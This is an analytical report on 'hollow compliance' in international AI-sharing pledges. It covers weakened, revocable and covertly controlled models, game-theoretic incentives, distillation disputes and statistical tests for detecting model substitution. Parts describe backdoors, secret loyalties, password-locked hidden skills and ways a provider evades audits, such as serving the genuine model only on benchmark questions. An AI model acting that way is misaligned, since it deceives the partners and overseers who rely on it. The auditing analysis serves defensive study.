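# Sharing AI with partner states in form only: weakened, revocable and covertly controlled systems

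## What does a pledge to share AI promise, and how can it be kept in form only?

A pledge to share artificial intelligence (AI) is a promise by a state that leads in the technology to let other states use some of what its companies have built. The leading state and the companies under its jurisdiction are the provider, and the partner state is the recipient. The recipient usually gives something in return, such as investment, political alignment or a commitment not to develop certain systems. Governments already make such promises. In November 2025 the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a memorandum on AI that gives the Kingdom "access to world-leading American systems", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). A year later the US Department of Commerce picked 33 groups of companies, some led by Microsoft and IBM, to market American AI abroad with government help, the news agency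 IANS reported in *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026).

A provider can meet the literal terms of a promise like the Saudi one and still provide far less than its partner expected. How far it can fall short depends on what exactly it shares.

### Models, weights and four ways of sharing them

A modern AI system is built around a model, a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question or a piece of computer code, into an output. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are often many billions of numbers. Developers train the model by adjusting the weights against huge amounts of data until the outputs become useful. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, describes weights as encoding the system's knowledge and guiding how the model processes inputs. The trained weights are stored as a file that is very expensive to produce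 but cheap to copy. Anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can run the model, and everyone else has to get access from someone who runs it.

Sharing can take several forms. The most limited is an application, a finished product such as a chatbot or a tool for reading medical scans. The recipient's officials can use the product, but the company behind it decides which model it uses. Hosted access also lets the recipient's programmers build their own software on top of the model. Their software sends requests to the model through an application programming interface (API), a channel that connects one piece of software to another, while the model still runs on computers that the provider controls. In the fullest form of sharing, the provider hands over the model's weights, and the recipient can run and alter the model on its own machines.

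*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a research report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists these three routes. In a fourth arrangement, between hosted access and a full handover, a company licensed by the provider runs the weights in a data centre in the recipient country. Sensitive data can then stay in the country, and the service keeps working if a cable abroad is cut. But the operator holds the weights and needs the provider's permission to use them, even though the arrangement can look much like ownership from the outside.

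Even an outright handover can be more or less complete. The OECD treats openness as a spectrum, since a developer can release weights with thin documentation or under a restrictive licence. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on search systems that an organisation can run for itself, says sovereignty includes the ability to build, deploy and maintain AI without an outside provider's continued cooperation. Having the weights of an existing model may not give an organisation as much control as it wants.

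### Sharing benefits and sharing power

Dennis and colleagues distinguish three things a state might share: access to models, the resources that go into development (computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods), and the financial proceeds, such as a portion of company profits or tax revenue. Money is the easiest to put to other uses, but it gives the recipient no AI of its own. Resources could in principle let the recipient build its own systems, but they depend heavily on one another. Data and algorithms are of limited value without chips to train on, and chips do little for a country that lacks the engineers to use them. A provider could therefore deliver exactly the resource it promised and leave the recipient roughly where it started.

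Public descriptions of the Saudi memorandum show how much a general phrase can cover. The White House fact sheet referred to American "systems", while the Saudi Gazette described an agreement based on advanced graphics processors (the chips that run AI), large data centres, and joint research with transfer of knowledge. Both descriptions can be accurate, but the first could lead a reader to expect the best American models, and the second mainly hardware. The fact sheet does not specify any model, time period or remedy if delivery falls short, though it is a summary and the memorandum itself may well be more specific.

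Whether shared AI disappoints a recipient also depends on why the recipient wanted it. Dennis and colleagues separate three motives for sharing: economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination, and the geopolitical aims of the states involved. Rented access to a good model may serve growth well, but it does much less for a country that wants to stop relying on foreigners. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) call the idea of "sharing" itself contested, because it may mirror dependency.

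Michel Justen's essay *Sharing the AI Windfall* (2024), on how the United States could use AI to obtain international agreements, distinguishes benefit-sharing from power-sharing. Benefit-sharing passes on gains from AI without much changing the balance of power between provider and recipient, while power-sharing makes the recipient significantly stronger relative to the provider. Cheaper medicines discovered with AI would normally count as a benefit. Unmonitored use of the provider's most powerful models would count as power, as would a real vote on how to develop the next ones. Justen admits that the line is fuzzy, since even a payment starts to look like power if it is large enough and the provider cannot take it back.

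The distinction matters because the provider may ask the recipient to give up power in exchange. Justen imagines the United States wanting China to stop developing extremely advanced AI. Ordinary benefits might not be enough, because China could fear that the United States would later abandon the deal with full control of the technology, leaving China with little in return. A friendly state that gives up its own AI programme has the same worry on a smaller scale, and needs to know whether it is getting power back. A promise of "access" does not settle this, because the same model can be a benefit or a transfer of power depending on who runs it, who monitors it, and who can switch it off.

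Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing could become a means of coercion in two ways. In one, a leading state puts new controls on technology that would otherwise have spread through ordinary trade, then offers to relax them in return for an agreement that mainly protects its own lead. In the other, the recipient builds public services and parts of its economy around the shared models, and the provider later threatens to withdraw the models unless the recipient adopts some policy. The second could happen even if the provider began in good faith, because the recipient would still have come to depend on the models. Both are scenarios, and the report does not document cases of either. They add that people with geopolitical motives may see this leverage as a reason to share.

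### The settings a provider can adjust

Justen lists nine options for a provider between refusing to share AI and handing over everything. The table compares each with a pledge that contains only the words "access to advanced AI".

| Setting | Turned down | Why the pledge still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | A narrow model, for healthcare say, replaces a general-purpose one | A good medical model is advanced AI |
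| Generation | The recipient gets a model one to three generations behind the best | "Advanced" has no date attached |
| Restrictions | Extra training and filters block whole classes of answers | The recipient can use the rest |
| Monitoring | The provider watches requests as they arrive | Access need not be private |
| Revocability | The provider keeps the weights and can end the service | There was access while it lasted |
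| Computing power | The recipient may use shared chips to run existing models, never to train new ones | Running a model is access |
| Development inputs | The provider passes on lesser datasets or methods and keeps the best | The pledge has no list of inputs |
| Speed | Responses come slowly, or only a few copies can run at once | Slow access is access |
| Disclosure | The provider reveals little about the model's design, training or relation to its other models | The pledge covers use and not documents |

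Justen proposes these settings in good faith, as ways for the United States to share widely while keeping its technological edge and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) includes limits in its definition of sharing, which is to happen "under conditions of safety". Preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities is one of its three pillars, alongside redistributing economic gains and transferring technology and skills. Any responsible arrangement has some limits, so a low setting does not by itself prove bad faith. But a provider that wants to look generous while giving little can use the same settings.

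Sharing an older generation of model is perhaps the easiest way to weaken what the recipient gets. Justen points out that an older model could still be better than anything ordinary customers can buy, if the leading state keeps its best work off the market. The recipient would then see a real improvement over what it had before, and the provider could truthfully call the model advanced. The provider could also limit speed by capping how many copies of the model the recipient can run. Much of the value of current AI comes from running many copies together on a large job, and a cap takes away most of that value. The limit is easy to overlook because the model's answers stay the same.

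Restrictions can also put two levels of ability under one name. *Project Greenhouse* recounts that when the American company Anthropic launched its model Fable 5, the service passed requests flagged by its safeguards, including some about biology and cybersecurity, to a less capable model. This was meant to prevent misuse, but a provider could use the same mechanism to give a partner state the strong model for routine questions and a weaker one wherever strategic advantage was at stake.

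Disclosure affects all the other settings. A recipient that knows which model it has, how the provider trained it and what stronger models exist can at least complain about the model's generation or filters. Without that information, it may not realize there is anything to complain about.

Official documents so far leave open most of the terms that determine what a partner receives. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) set the rules for the groups of companies that Commerce went on to select. Each group had to offer a "full-stack" package of five layers, running from chips and data systems through models to security measures and applications. US content should presumptively make up at least 51 percent of the hardware's value, and Americans must own and control at least 51 percent of the firm that holds the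 rights to the model, with an alternative route for models whose weights are public. The conditions on models cover who owns and supports them, but set no minimum generation and no period for which a foreign buyer can count on the service. These omissions need not reflect bad faith, since the notice is a call to sellers and such terms would normally belong in the contracts that follow. But a partner government offered "full-stack American AI" learns much about where the goods come from and little about how advanced the models will be or how long it can rely on them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise saw gaps in the policy behind the American deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, including in oversight mechanisms and approaches to AI sovereignty.

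### Hollow compliance

Hollow compliance means delivering something that meets the wording of a sharing pledge while withholding the quality, continuity or independence that the recipient was led to expect. The phrase is not an established term in the literature. Quality, continuity and independence can each serve as a test for hollow compliance.

Quality concerns whether the delivered system is as capable as the one promised. That depends on its breadth, generation, restrictions and speed, and on how much computing power is behind the model.

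Continuity means that the recipient could go on using the system even if the provider objected. It depends most obviously on whether access can be revoked. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic suspended two of its models for every customer after a US government order. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a study of how far states can secure their own AI capability, advises dependent states to store model weights locally as a fallback, with enough chips to run them. On this view, a hosted copy of a freely available model is not enough, because someone can cut off access to that too.

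Independence means that the system serves the recipient without hidden influence by the provider. A model might contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input or condition occurs. It might also have a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to advance some party's interests. Neither is on Justen's list, which covers things a provider might openly negotiate. Only hidden influence reduces independence. If the provider tells the recipient that the model will refuse questions about weapons, for example, the refusal lowers quality but leaves independence intact.

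Sharing in form only differs from open refusal and announced restrictions, where the recipient knows what it isn't getting and can plan accordingly. In September 2026, for example, the White House wanted the US government to review new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests AI for dangers, could examine them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Washington had reversed the decision by mid-October, according to a Telegraph account carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The request was public, and nobody gave the institute a lesser model under the name of the real one.

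Hollow compliance is different from honest failure, where a data centre burns down, a model turns out worse than its makers believed, or a legislature refuses the money. It is also different from openly missing a target. Rich countries have long had a United Nations target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in development aid, and Dennis and colleagues note that only a handful have met it. They reasonably take this as a reason for recipients to distrust promises about AI. But anyone can see a missed spending target in the accounts. Hollow compliance is harder to deal with because, on paper, the provider has delivered.

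The phrase "led to expect" is the weak spot in the definition. A recipient that signs a contract for hosted access takes a risk if the provider can end it on thirty days' notice, but the provider does not cheat by using that clause. The case is different if the provider's ministers described a permanent partnership throughout the negotiations and the clause appeared late, in an annex. Expectations come from speeches, briefings and the price the recipient paid, and the two sides will remember them differently. Vague wording may also have suited both governments when they signed. In some cases, outsiders will be unable to agree on whether the definition applies.

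The definition does not depend on the provider's motive. A provider may weaken a model to stop terrorists from misusing it or to keep an ally weak. If it conceals the change, the recipient is missing the same thing in both cases.

### One pledge, four deliveries

Suppose a recipient agrees to close its own programme for building advanced models. In return, the provider signs a single sentence promising "access to advanced AI". During the talks, the provider's officials said this means permanent access to the best model available, across the whole government, with no hidden conditions or controls. The recipient has enough chips to run whatever weights it receives. Here are four things the provider could deliver. "At risk" means that the provider has done nothing hidden so far but could change the system at any time without the recipient's agreement.

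| Delivery | Quality | Continuity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access to the current best model, which the provider can end at will | Met | Not met | At risk |
| A licensed local operator running that model, with enough capacity for one ministry | Not met | Partly met | At risk |
| Outright transfer of the weights of a model two generations old | Not met | Met | Met |
| Outright transfer of the current best weights, with a secret loyalty trained in | Met | Met | Not met |

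All four satisfy the sentence the provider signed. The licensed operator is rated "partly" for continuity because its machines are in the recipient's country and would keep running if the connection were cut, but would have to stop if the provider withdrew the licence. It fails on quality, even though it runs the best model, because it serves only one ministry and the officials had spoken of the whole government.

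The rows also suggest that the main risk depends on how the model is shared. A provider that hosts the model has little need to weaken it, because the provider can always threaten to switch it off. Once the provider hands over the weights, it loses that threat, so it must already have built in any advantage it still wants over the recipient, either as lower capability or as hidden behaviour. A recipient that negotiates only for the weights may therefore secure continued access but receive a weakened or covertly controlled model.

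These scores apply on the day of delivery and would change over time. After two years of rapid progress, the recipient with hosted access might be using a much newer model, if the provider had kept upgrading the service. The recipient that was given the best weights at the start could still run them, but they would be far behind the best by then. If both sides understood the pledge to cover advanced AI as it develops, that recipient would need new weights every year or so, and the provider could decline to send them.

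## Why would a dominant power deliver less than it promised?

When a partner offers something in return for AI, the provider can deliver in full, refuse openly, or take what the partner offers and hand over a hollow version. A short calculation shows when the hollow version serves the provider best. It leaves out a great deal but shows which quantities matter, and a growing lead in AI shifts most of them against the partner.

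### The provider's sums

Suppose the provider gains B from what the partner gives in return, and would lose power worth L by sharing fully. If it delivers a hollow version instead, the partner has a chance q of finding out, in which case the provider would lose P through reduced trade, a damaged alliance and any part of B that the partner can take back. Full delivery is then worth B − L to the provider, open refusal 0, and hollow delivery B − qP on average. Hollow delivery is the best choice when qP is smaller than both L and B.

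Suppose B is 50, L is 40 and P is 100, in arbitrary units. Full delivery is then worth 10 to the provider, and hollow delivery is worth 50 minus 100q, where q is the chance of discovery. Hollow delivery is better for the provider if q is below 0.4. At a q of 0.2, for instance, it is worth 30. If q is between 0.4 and 0.5, hollow delivery is worse than full delivery but still better than refusing. Above 0.5, it is worse than both.

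A larger offer from the partner doesn't make the provider more likely to deliver in full here, because the provider collects B whether its delivery is full or hollow. The choice between the two depends only on L and qP. Raising B from 50 to 80 makes the provider keener to sign but leaves the threshold at 0.4.

In real cases, even a hollow delivery usually gives the partner something. If the provider loses a quarter of L by handing over an older model, the threshold in the example falls from 0.4 to 0.3. Some governments also dislike breaking their word even when nobody will notice, which counts against cheating just as a penalty does. Nobody can reliably estimate B or L for an actual agreement, so the example is useful mainly for seeing what happens when the quantities change.

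### How a growing lead changes the choice

As the provider's lead grows, L rises because full sharing gives away a larger advantage, and P falls because the provider depends less on the partner's trade and goodwill. B may hold steady for a while, then fall once the provider's own AI can supply most of what the partner used to offer. The figures below are invented, and the first row repeats the example above.

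| Situation | B | L | P | Value of full delivery | Hollow delivery is best while q is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest lead | 50 | 40 | 100 | 10 | 0.4 |
| Wider lead | 50 | 60 | 80 | −10 | 0.63 |
| Commanding lead | 50 | 80 | 50 | −30 | 1 |
| Commanding lead, partner has little to offer | 10 | 80 | 50 | −70 | 0.2 |

With the wider lead, the provider already loses more than it gains by delivering in full, so the honest course would be to refuse. With a commanding lead, it gains by cheating unless discovery is certain. In the last row, the partner has little left to offer, so the provider has little reason to pretend and will often just refuse. The temptation to cheat is greatest when the provider is strong enough that the penalty matters little and the partner still has something worth taking.

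The delay between signing and delivery makes this worse. A provider might sign when its lead is small and owe delivery when its lead is large. By then the partner may have closed its own AI programme, and the provider keeps that benefit whatever it does next. Openly refusing to deliver would incur the full penalty P, while hollow delivery would incur an expected penalty of only qP, so the provider loses less by cheating quietly unless discovery is certain.

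In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) call the underlying difficulty the power shift problem. They study a different promise, asking how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Such a promise has to hold when the state that made it is far stronger, and incentives that look substantial today may not look so then. If AI brings enormous economic growth, losing a sum of money that would hurt now could become trivial.

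Reputation has the same problem. States usually hold one another to account through repeated dealings, which only works if they will have later chances to retaliate. A state with overwhelming AI might leave the others without those chances. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained by it. They think there would always be some reputational penalty, but expect it to be too small to make a promise believable on its own. Voters may well care more about promises to allies, so the penalty for a hollow sharing deal is probably somewhat larger than the one Patell and Guest describe.

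Their type shift problem is that a state's intentions may change. In game theory, a state's "type" is the set of its characteristics that others cannot observe. Here, it is how much the state would want to exploit its advantage. Patell and Guest allow a probability p that a restrained state turns aggressive before it gains its advantage, whereas standard models assume that type stays fixed. The other state loses c if it fights now, and a larger amount V if it waits and the stronger state exploits it. It will accept the promise only if p is no greater than c/V. If V is twenty times c, it will reject the promise when p is just above 5 percent, even if everyone agrees that today's leaders are sincere.

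A partner in a sharing deal has less at stake than a state deciding whether to go to war, but the same doubt applies. A dominant power may deliver less than it promised without ever having planned to deceive anyone, because the ministers who sign may have left office or changed their minds by the time delivery is due. Washington reversed its position on British testing of American models within weeks, under the same president.

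Partners' prospects are better if the provider's advantage is uncertain or temporary. Patell and Guest stress that a state may not be sure a decisive advantage is possible, and may expect to catch up later. A provider that expects rivals to catch up will need partners again, so it has more reason to worry about P.

### Why paying in advance proves little

To convince its partner that it will keep its promise, a provider could spend money early, for example by training thousands of the partner's engineers for free before delivering any model. Economists and political scientists call this a sunk cost because the provider can't recover the money whatever it does later. The partner may then trust the provider, assuming that only an honest one would spend the money.

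But in the first example, where the chance of discovery is 0.2, a dishonest provider would make any advance payment that an honest one would. An honest provider, one that would deliver in full, gains 10 from the deal, while a dishonest one gains 30. If the partner asks for 5 in advance, both will pay. If it asks for 15, the honest provider will refuse, while the dishonest one will pay and still gain 15.

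Patell and Guest prove a version of this result for restraint. In their model, an aggressive state has more to gain than a restrained one from being left alone until it is strong, so it will match any sunk cost that the restrained state would pay. Later costs, such as a fixed annual grant, are no better if the provider owes them regardless of its conduct. A deposit that the provider loses only if it cheats is different because it adds to P.

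### Security reasons for holding back

So far, L has covered only lost power. A responsible provider also has to count the harm that others could do with what it shares, and some of that harm would fall on the partner too.

Misuse is the most familiar concern. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that a preview of the company's Mythos model helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The same skill would help an attacker find bugs to exploit, and Anthropic gave the preview only to selected partners. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also sees credible risks to critical infrastructure from the cyber abilities of current models. The risk depends heavily on the form of sharing. A provider can cut off someone who misuses a hosted model, but Dennis and colleagues note that under some kinds of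 access, nobody can recall a capability once it has spread. Anyone with the model's weights can also cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

Theft is a related worry. Helen Toner, who heads CSET, calls models the "crown jewels" of AI companies. Toner (2026) explains in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that the weights of a leading model probably fill several terabytes, which makes them awkward but not impossible to steal. A thief would get the model's abilities without needing the team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. Each additional data centre that holds a copy gives thieves another place to break into. But the thefts Toner lists did not involve the weights of a leading model. An intruder took technical information from OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, a US court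 convicted Linwei Ding in January 2026 of taking confidential material from Google, much of it about chips, and hackers took four terabytes of data from a supplier of training datasets. These cases show that determined people target these companies, which is some evidence, but not proof, that weights are at risk too.

Secrets can also leak to rivals without a break-in. Toner notes that a valuable training method may fit into a single sentence, and that researchers often take such methods with them when they change jobs. A provider that has promised to share its methods cannot realistically control where they go next.

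### Distillation and the dispute with China

Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, for example on its answers to millions of questions. Companies routinely do this with their own models, as Google does to make its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. It becomes contentious when a competitor does it without permission. Toner reports that Anthropic linked three Chinese firms to more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million interactions that it judged to be distillation attempts.

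Distillation complicates a sharing pledge because it requires only hosted access to a model, not its weights. A provider can therefore keep its best model on its own computers and still help a rival catch up. Distillation cannot copy a model wholesale, but it can speed up a rival's training or let the rival skip some stages.

In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, formally accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies said the companies got around regional restrictions through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations".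 They accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but called it the core of these companies' strategy.

Beijing rejected the charge the next day. The Foreign Ministry told Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to its own efforts, Chan (2026) reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. The Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese firms. Chen and Li (2026) reported this reply in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which also complained that the agencies had offered no evidence.

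The two governments are partly arguing about different things, since the Commerce Ministry defended distillation in general, while the American complaint was about evading restrictions and breaching terms of use. It is also unclear how much distillation has helped China. Toner, testifying five months before the advisory, found strong evidence that Chinese firms were distilling American models but thought this was unlikely to be the main reason they were keeping up. If Toner is right, a provider that cuts partners off to stop distillation may seriously damage its relations with them for a modest gain in security. But the risk is real enough that a provider could cite it in good faith.

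### When prudence and bad faith look the same

The agencies recommended that American companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so that the copied answers are less useful. The changes have to be subtle because, according to the agencies, distillers run sophisticated quality checks to spot countermeasures. This is official advice to give certain users a worse service without telling them. It was aimed at suspected distillers, and nothing suggests that anyone has used it against a partner government. But a company that follows the advice will have built the tools to secretly weaken a partner government's service too.

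A partner could also receive the weaker service by accident. The agencies' warning signs include new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage and traffic on the scale of a large enterprise. A health ministry launching a national service would look much like that, as would a ministry sending thousands of test questions to check whether it has the model it paid for. Toner warns that many measures against distillation are likely to also flag legitimate activity.

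Suppose a partner receives a model two generations old with its cybersecurity skills removed. The provider may have done this because the partner's data centres are easy to break into, or to keep the partner dependent. Examining the model would not reveal which, because the file would be the same either way. The provider may also have more than one reason. Its intelligence agency may fear theft while its trade ministry wants to protect a lead, and both would support the same restriction.

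The two motives can also merge in one argument. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China, partly because, it argues, a close race would push companies to release models without proper safety precautions. The company also has a commercial interest in weaker competition. Its paper concerns a rival, and it wants partners to adopt American AI widely. But a government could sincerely apply the same reasoning to a partner that was becoming too capable.

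A genuine security concern also makes cheating more tempting. It raises L, which makes full delivery less attractive, and it gives the provider an excuse if the partner finds out. If the provider in the first example can explain away half of all discoveries as security measures and avoid any penalty for them, hollow delivery is better for the provider than full delivery until q reaches 0.8, double the original threshold.

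A provider can instead announce the restriction and accept a lower price. Suppose the partner would pay 30 for an openly restricted model, and the provider loses 10 in power by supplying it. The provider then gains 20, compared with 10 from full delivery. Hiding the restriction keeps the price at 50, so the provider gains 40 minus 100q, which is more than 20 only if q is below 0.2. Security may therefore explain why a provider restricts a model, but hiding the restriction needs a separate reason. Distillation is sometimes that reason, because telling a distiller about a countermeasure helps the distiller defeat it. This is a good reason not to warn an anonymous account, but a much weaker one for not telling a partner government, in confidence, that such measures exist and what might trigger them.

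### What a provider gains by sharing honestly

The sums so far count only what the partner hands over under the agreement. A good delivery may bring further gains, because a partner that is happy with the system will buy more of it, train its workers on it and write rules that suit it. If those gains are worth 25 and a hollow delivery brings none of them, full delivery in the first example is worth 35, and cheating is the better choice only while q is under 0.15. The partner can now also use advance payments to judge whether a government values the long relationship. With q at 0.2, a government that does would pay up to 35 for the deal, while one that expects to be gone before the gains arrive would pay no more than 30.

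Anthropic lists global distribution and model capability among four fronts in the competition with China. It argues that China could make up for weaker models by spreading cheap, subsidised ones around the world. China is offering such models. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on July 9, 2026* (2026), the spokesperson presented Chinese open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen as a way for developing countries to benefit from AI. Chen and Li cite figures showing that, by early September 2026, Chinese models had been used more than American ones for 19 weeks running on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. The figures cover only one service and were reported in a state newspaper, but they suggest that customers who dislike an American model have alternatives.

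Competition of this kind mostly protects quality, because a ministry can compare two models on its own work and switch if one is worse. It does less to protect continuity, since a customer may not learn how easily the provider can withdraw a service until the provider does so. It does even less to protect independence, since covert control may leave no sign for the customer to notice. A provider can also build a large market share while remaining free to cut off access. The commercial case is therefore a good argument for sharing capable systems but a weaker one for giving up control over them.

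Sharing AI could also spread safety standards. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a leading state could make access conditional on joining safety agreements, which would give countries without advanced AI a reason to accept rules they might otherwise ignore. Some sharing also protects the provider directly. AI that strengthens a partner's cyber defences can stop an attack before it crosses a border, and the United States already shares satellite-tracking data with other governments, including China's, to prevent collisions in space. However, Dennis and colleagues also cite models of AI competition in which sharing technology narrows the gap enough to draw a lagging state into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

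Allies matter most when they control something the provider needs. American limits on chip exports to China depend on cooperation from Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which are all part of the chip supply chain. If one of them discovered that the AI system it had received was weakened, revocable or covertly controlled, it could loosen its own export controls and undermine the American limits. A country with no role in the supply chain has less to withhold, and its main threat is to switch to a Chinese supplier.

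## Can a partner tell if it has been given a weaker model?

An ally can punish a provider for supplying a weakened model only if it finds out, so the threat of retaliation deters little unless q, the chance of discovery in the calculations above, is reasonably high. Since 2024, researchers have measured something close to q for commercial AI services, whose customers may pay for one model and get answers from a cheaper one. The tests have become good at catching this, but nearly all of them compare the service with a reference model (a known genuine copy), which a partner government may have no way to get.

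### How a provider can weaken a model

A provider can deliver an older model, or use distillation to train a smaller one that imitates its best model. The smaller model costs less to run and picks up much of the larger one's style, which helps it pass a casual inspection.

A provider can compress a model's weights by rounding each number so that it takes up less memory, for example 8 bits instead of 16. Engineers call this quantisation, and honest companies often do it to save money. A provider can also leave the weights unchanged and reduce the computing time used for each answer. Many current models write out long working before they reply, and if they have to stop early, they often get difficult problems wrong.

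In silent routing, software in front of the model passes some requests to a cheaper one. A provider might reroute every tenth request, or only requests on subjects it considers sensitive.

A provider can also target particular skills. It can remove a skill by leaving the relevant material out of training or by training the model to unlearn it. It can also hide a skill by training the model to do badly at certain tasks unless the request contains a password that only the provider knows.

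| Method | What ordinary users might notice | Could a partner holding the weights undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Older generation | Worse results on hard tasks | No |
| Smaller imitation | Gaps in obscure knowledge and hard reasoning | No |
| Compressed weights | Usually very little | No, the lost precision is gone |
| Less computing time | Quick but shallow answers | Yes, by letting the model work for longer |
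| Silent routing | Uneven quality | Yes, the partner would do its own routing |
| Removed skill | Nothing outside that field | Partly, by paying to train the skill back in |
| Hidden skill | Nothing outside that field | Often, with a few correct examples |

A provider can shorten the computing time or reroute requests only while it hosts the model. The other five methods also work when it hands over the weights. All seven make the model less capable on at least some tasks, whereas a hidden loyalty need not lower its scores.

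### A disclosed reduction and an announced tier

In October 2026 Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish, and said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The company removed cybersecurity data from the training texts and from the exercises in which the model learns by trial and error. On the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model scored 81 percent, against 90.5 percent for an unfiltered version, according to a Reuters report carried by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA in *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026).

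The filtered model was still much better at hacking than its predecessor, which scored 33 percent, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. A customer who upgraded would therefore have seen a gain of 48 points and no sign that another 9.5 were missing. Outsiders know about the reduction because Moonshot announced it. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, pointed out that nobody outside the company could check its numbers until the weights came out. Even with the weights, outsiders can check only the filtered model's 81 percent, because Moonshot chose not to release the version that scored 90.5 percent.

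Anthropic instead set different access rules for its two top models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. Fable was widely available, while Mythos was mostly restricted to vetted organisations, as Martin (2026) reported in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*. This difference in access does not by itself show how far apart the models are in ability. Fable also has the safeguards mentioned earlier, which pass some requests to a less capable model.

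Moonshot changed the model itself, so every user gets the same reduced version. Anthropic sorts its users into tiers, and a user that passes its vetting can move up. Neither company concealed its approach, so neither case is hollow compliance. But a provider that runs both a stronger and a more restricted service could give a partner the restricted one under the stronger one's name. The partner would then want to compare the service it received with the actual stronger one.

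### Comparing a service with a genuine copy

A single answer proves little, because a model's output is partly random (a setting called temperature controls how random) and it rarely produces the same long reply twice. An auditor therefore collects many answers from both the suspect service and a reference model, then uses a two-sample test to judge whether the two sets could have come from the same source.

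In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a version that needs only text. In their main simulations, they used 25 Wikipedia fragments as prompts and collected an average of ten continuations per prompt from both the reference model and the suspect model. They compared pairs of answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both had the same token. Averaging these counts gives the similarity among the reference answers (R), among the suspect answers (S), and between reference and suspect answers (C). The test statistic is R + S − 2C.

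If both sides run the same model, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. But if answers match at 12 positions within each group and only 9 between groups, the result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9), or 6. To see whether 6 could be luck, the auditor can shuffle the labels "reference" and "suspect" at random, recalculate, and repeat this perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles give a result as large as the real one, the auditor concludes that the two sides differ.

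With those ten answers per prompt, the test detected a median of 77.4 percent of altered models across several kinds of compression and watermarking (adding a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made). It was better at detecting swaps to another model, missing only some within Meta's Llama family, where it distinguished the small and large versions of Llama 3.1 75 percent of the time.

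Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services running four Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A changed setting can also produce a difference, so a difference does not prove that the service was worse. But some services were about as far from Meta's weights as a different model would be. The comparison was possible only because Meta had published the weights.

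### Providers that try to avoid detection

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines providers that actively hide a substitution. One way to detect this is to train a classifier to recognise each model's writing style. Earlier researchers had used this method to tell unrelated models apart with about 98 percent accuracy, but when Cai and colleagues used it to tell models from their own compressed versions, accuracy fell to around 50 percent, equivalent to guessing. Asking the model what it is worked no better. Models could sometimes name their family, but they gave reliable technical details less than 5 percent of the time, and a hidden instruction from the provider could make them give a different name.

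When random routing sent only 20 percent of queries to the compressed model, the two-sample test raised an alarm no more often than it would for an honest service. Benchmarks, the standard exams for AI models, have a different weakness because their questions are public. A provider can recognise those questions, answer them with the genuine model and use a cheaper one for everything else.

A partner that fails to notice compression may have lost almost nothing, or quite a lot in one subject. The compressed version of the large Llama 3 model scored 77.8 percent on a broad multiple-choice exam, against 78.2 percent for the original. Compression did more damage to the small Llama 3, whose score on a mathematics test fell from 20.4 to 15.2 percent.

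The strongest software method in the study compares the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next token, which are very sensitive to changes in the weights. But the auditor needs its own copy of the model, and the provider can stop reporting the probabilities. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method could reliably catch a determined provider.

### The tests of 2026

Later tests have narrowed that gap, and field studies suggest that substitution is common in at least one part of the market. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited three "shadow APIs", grey-market services that resell access to well-known models. Of the 24 model services examined, 11 failed an identity test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8 percent of medical licensing questions correctly through the official service, but only about 37 percent through the resellers.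 These are unofficial sellers, mostly run anonymously, so the failure rate is weak evidence of what a government would receive under a treaty.

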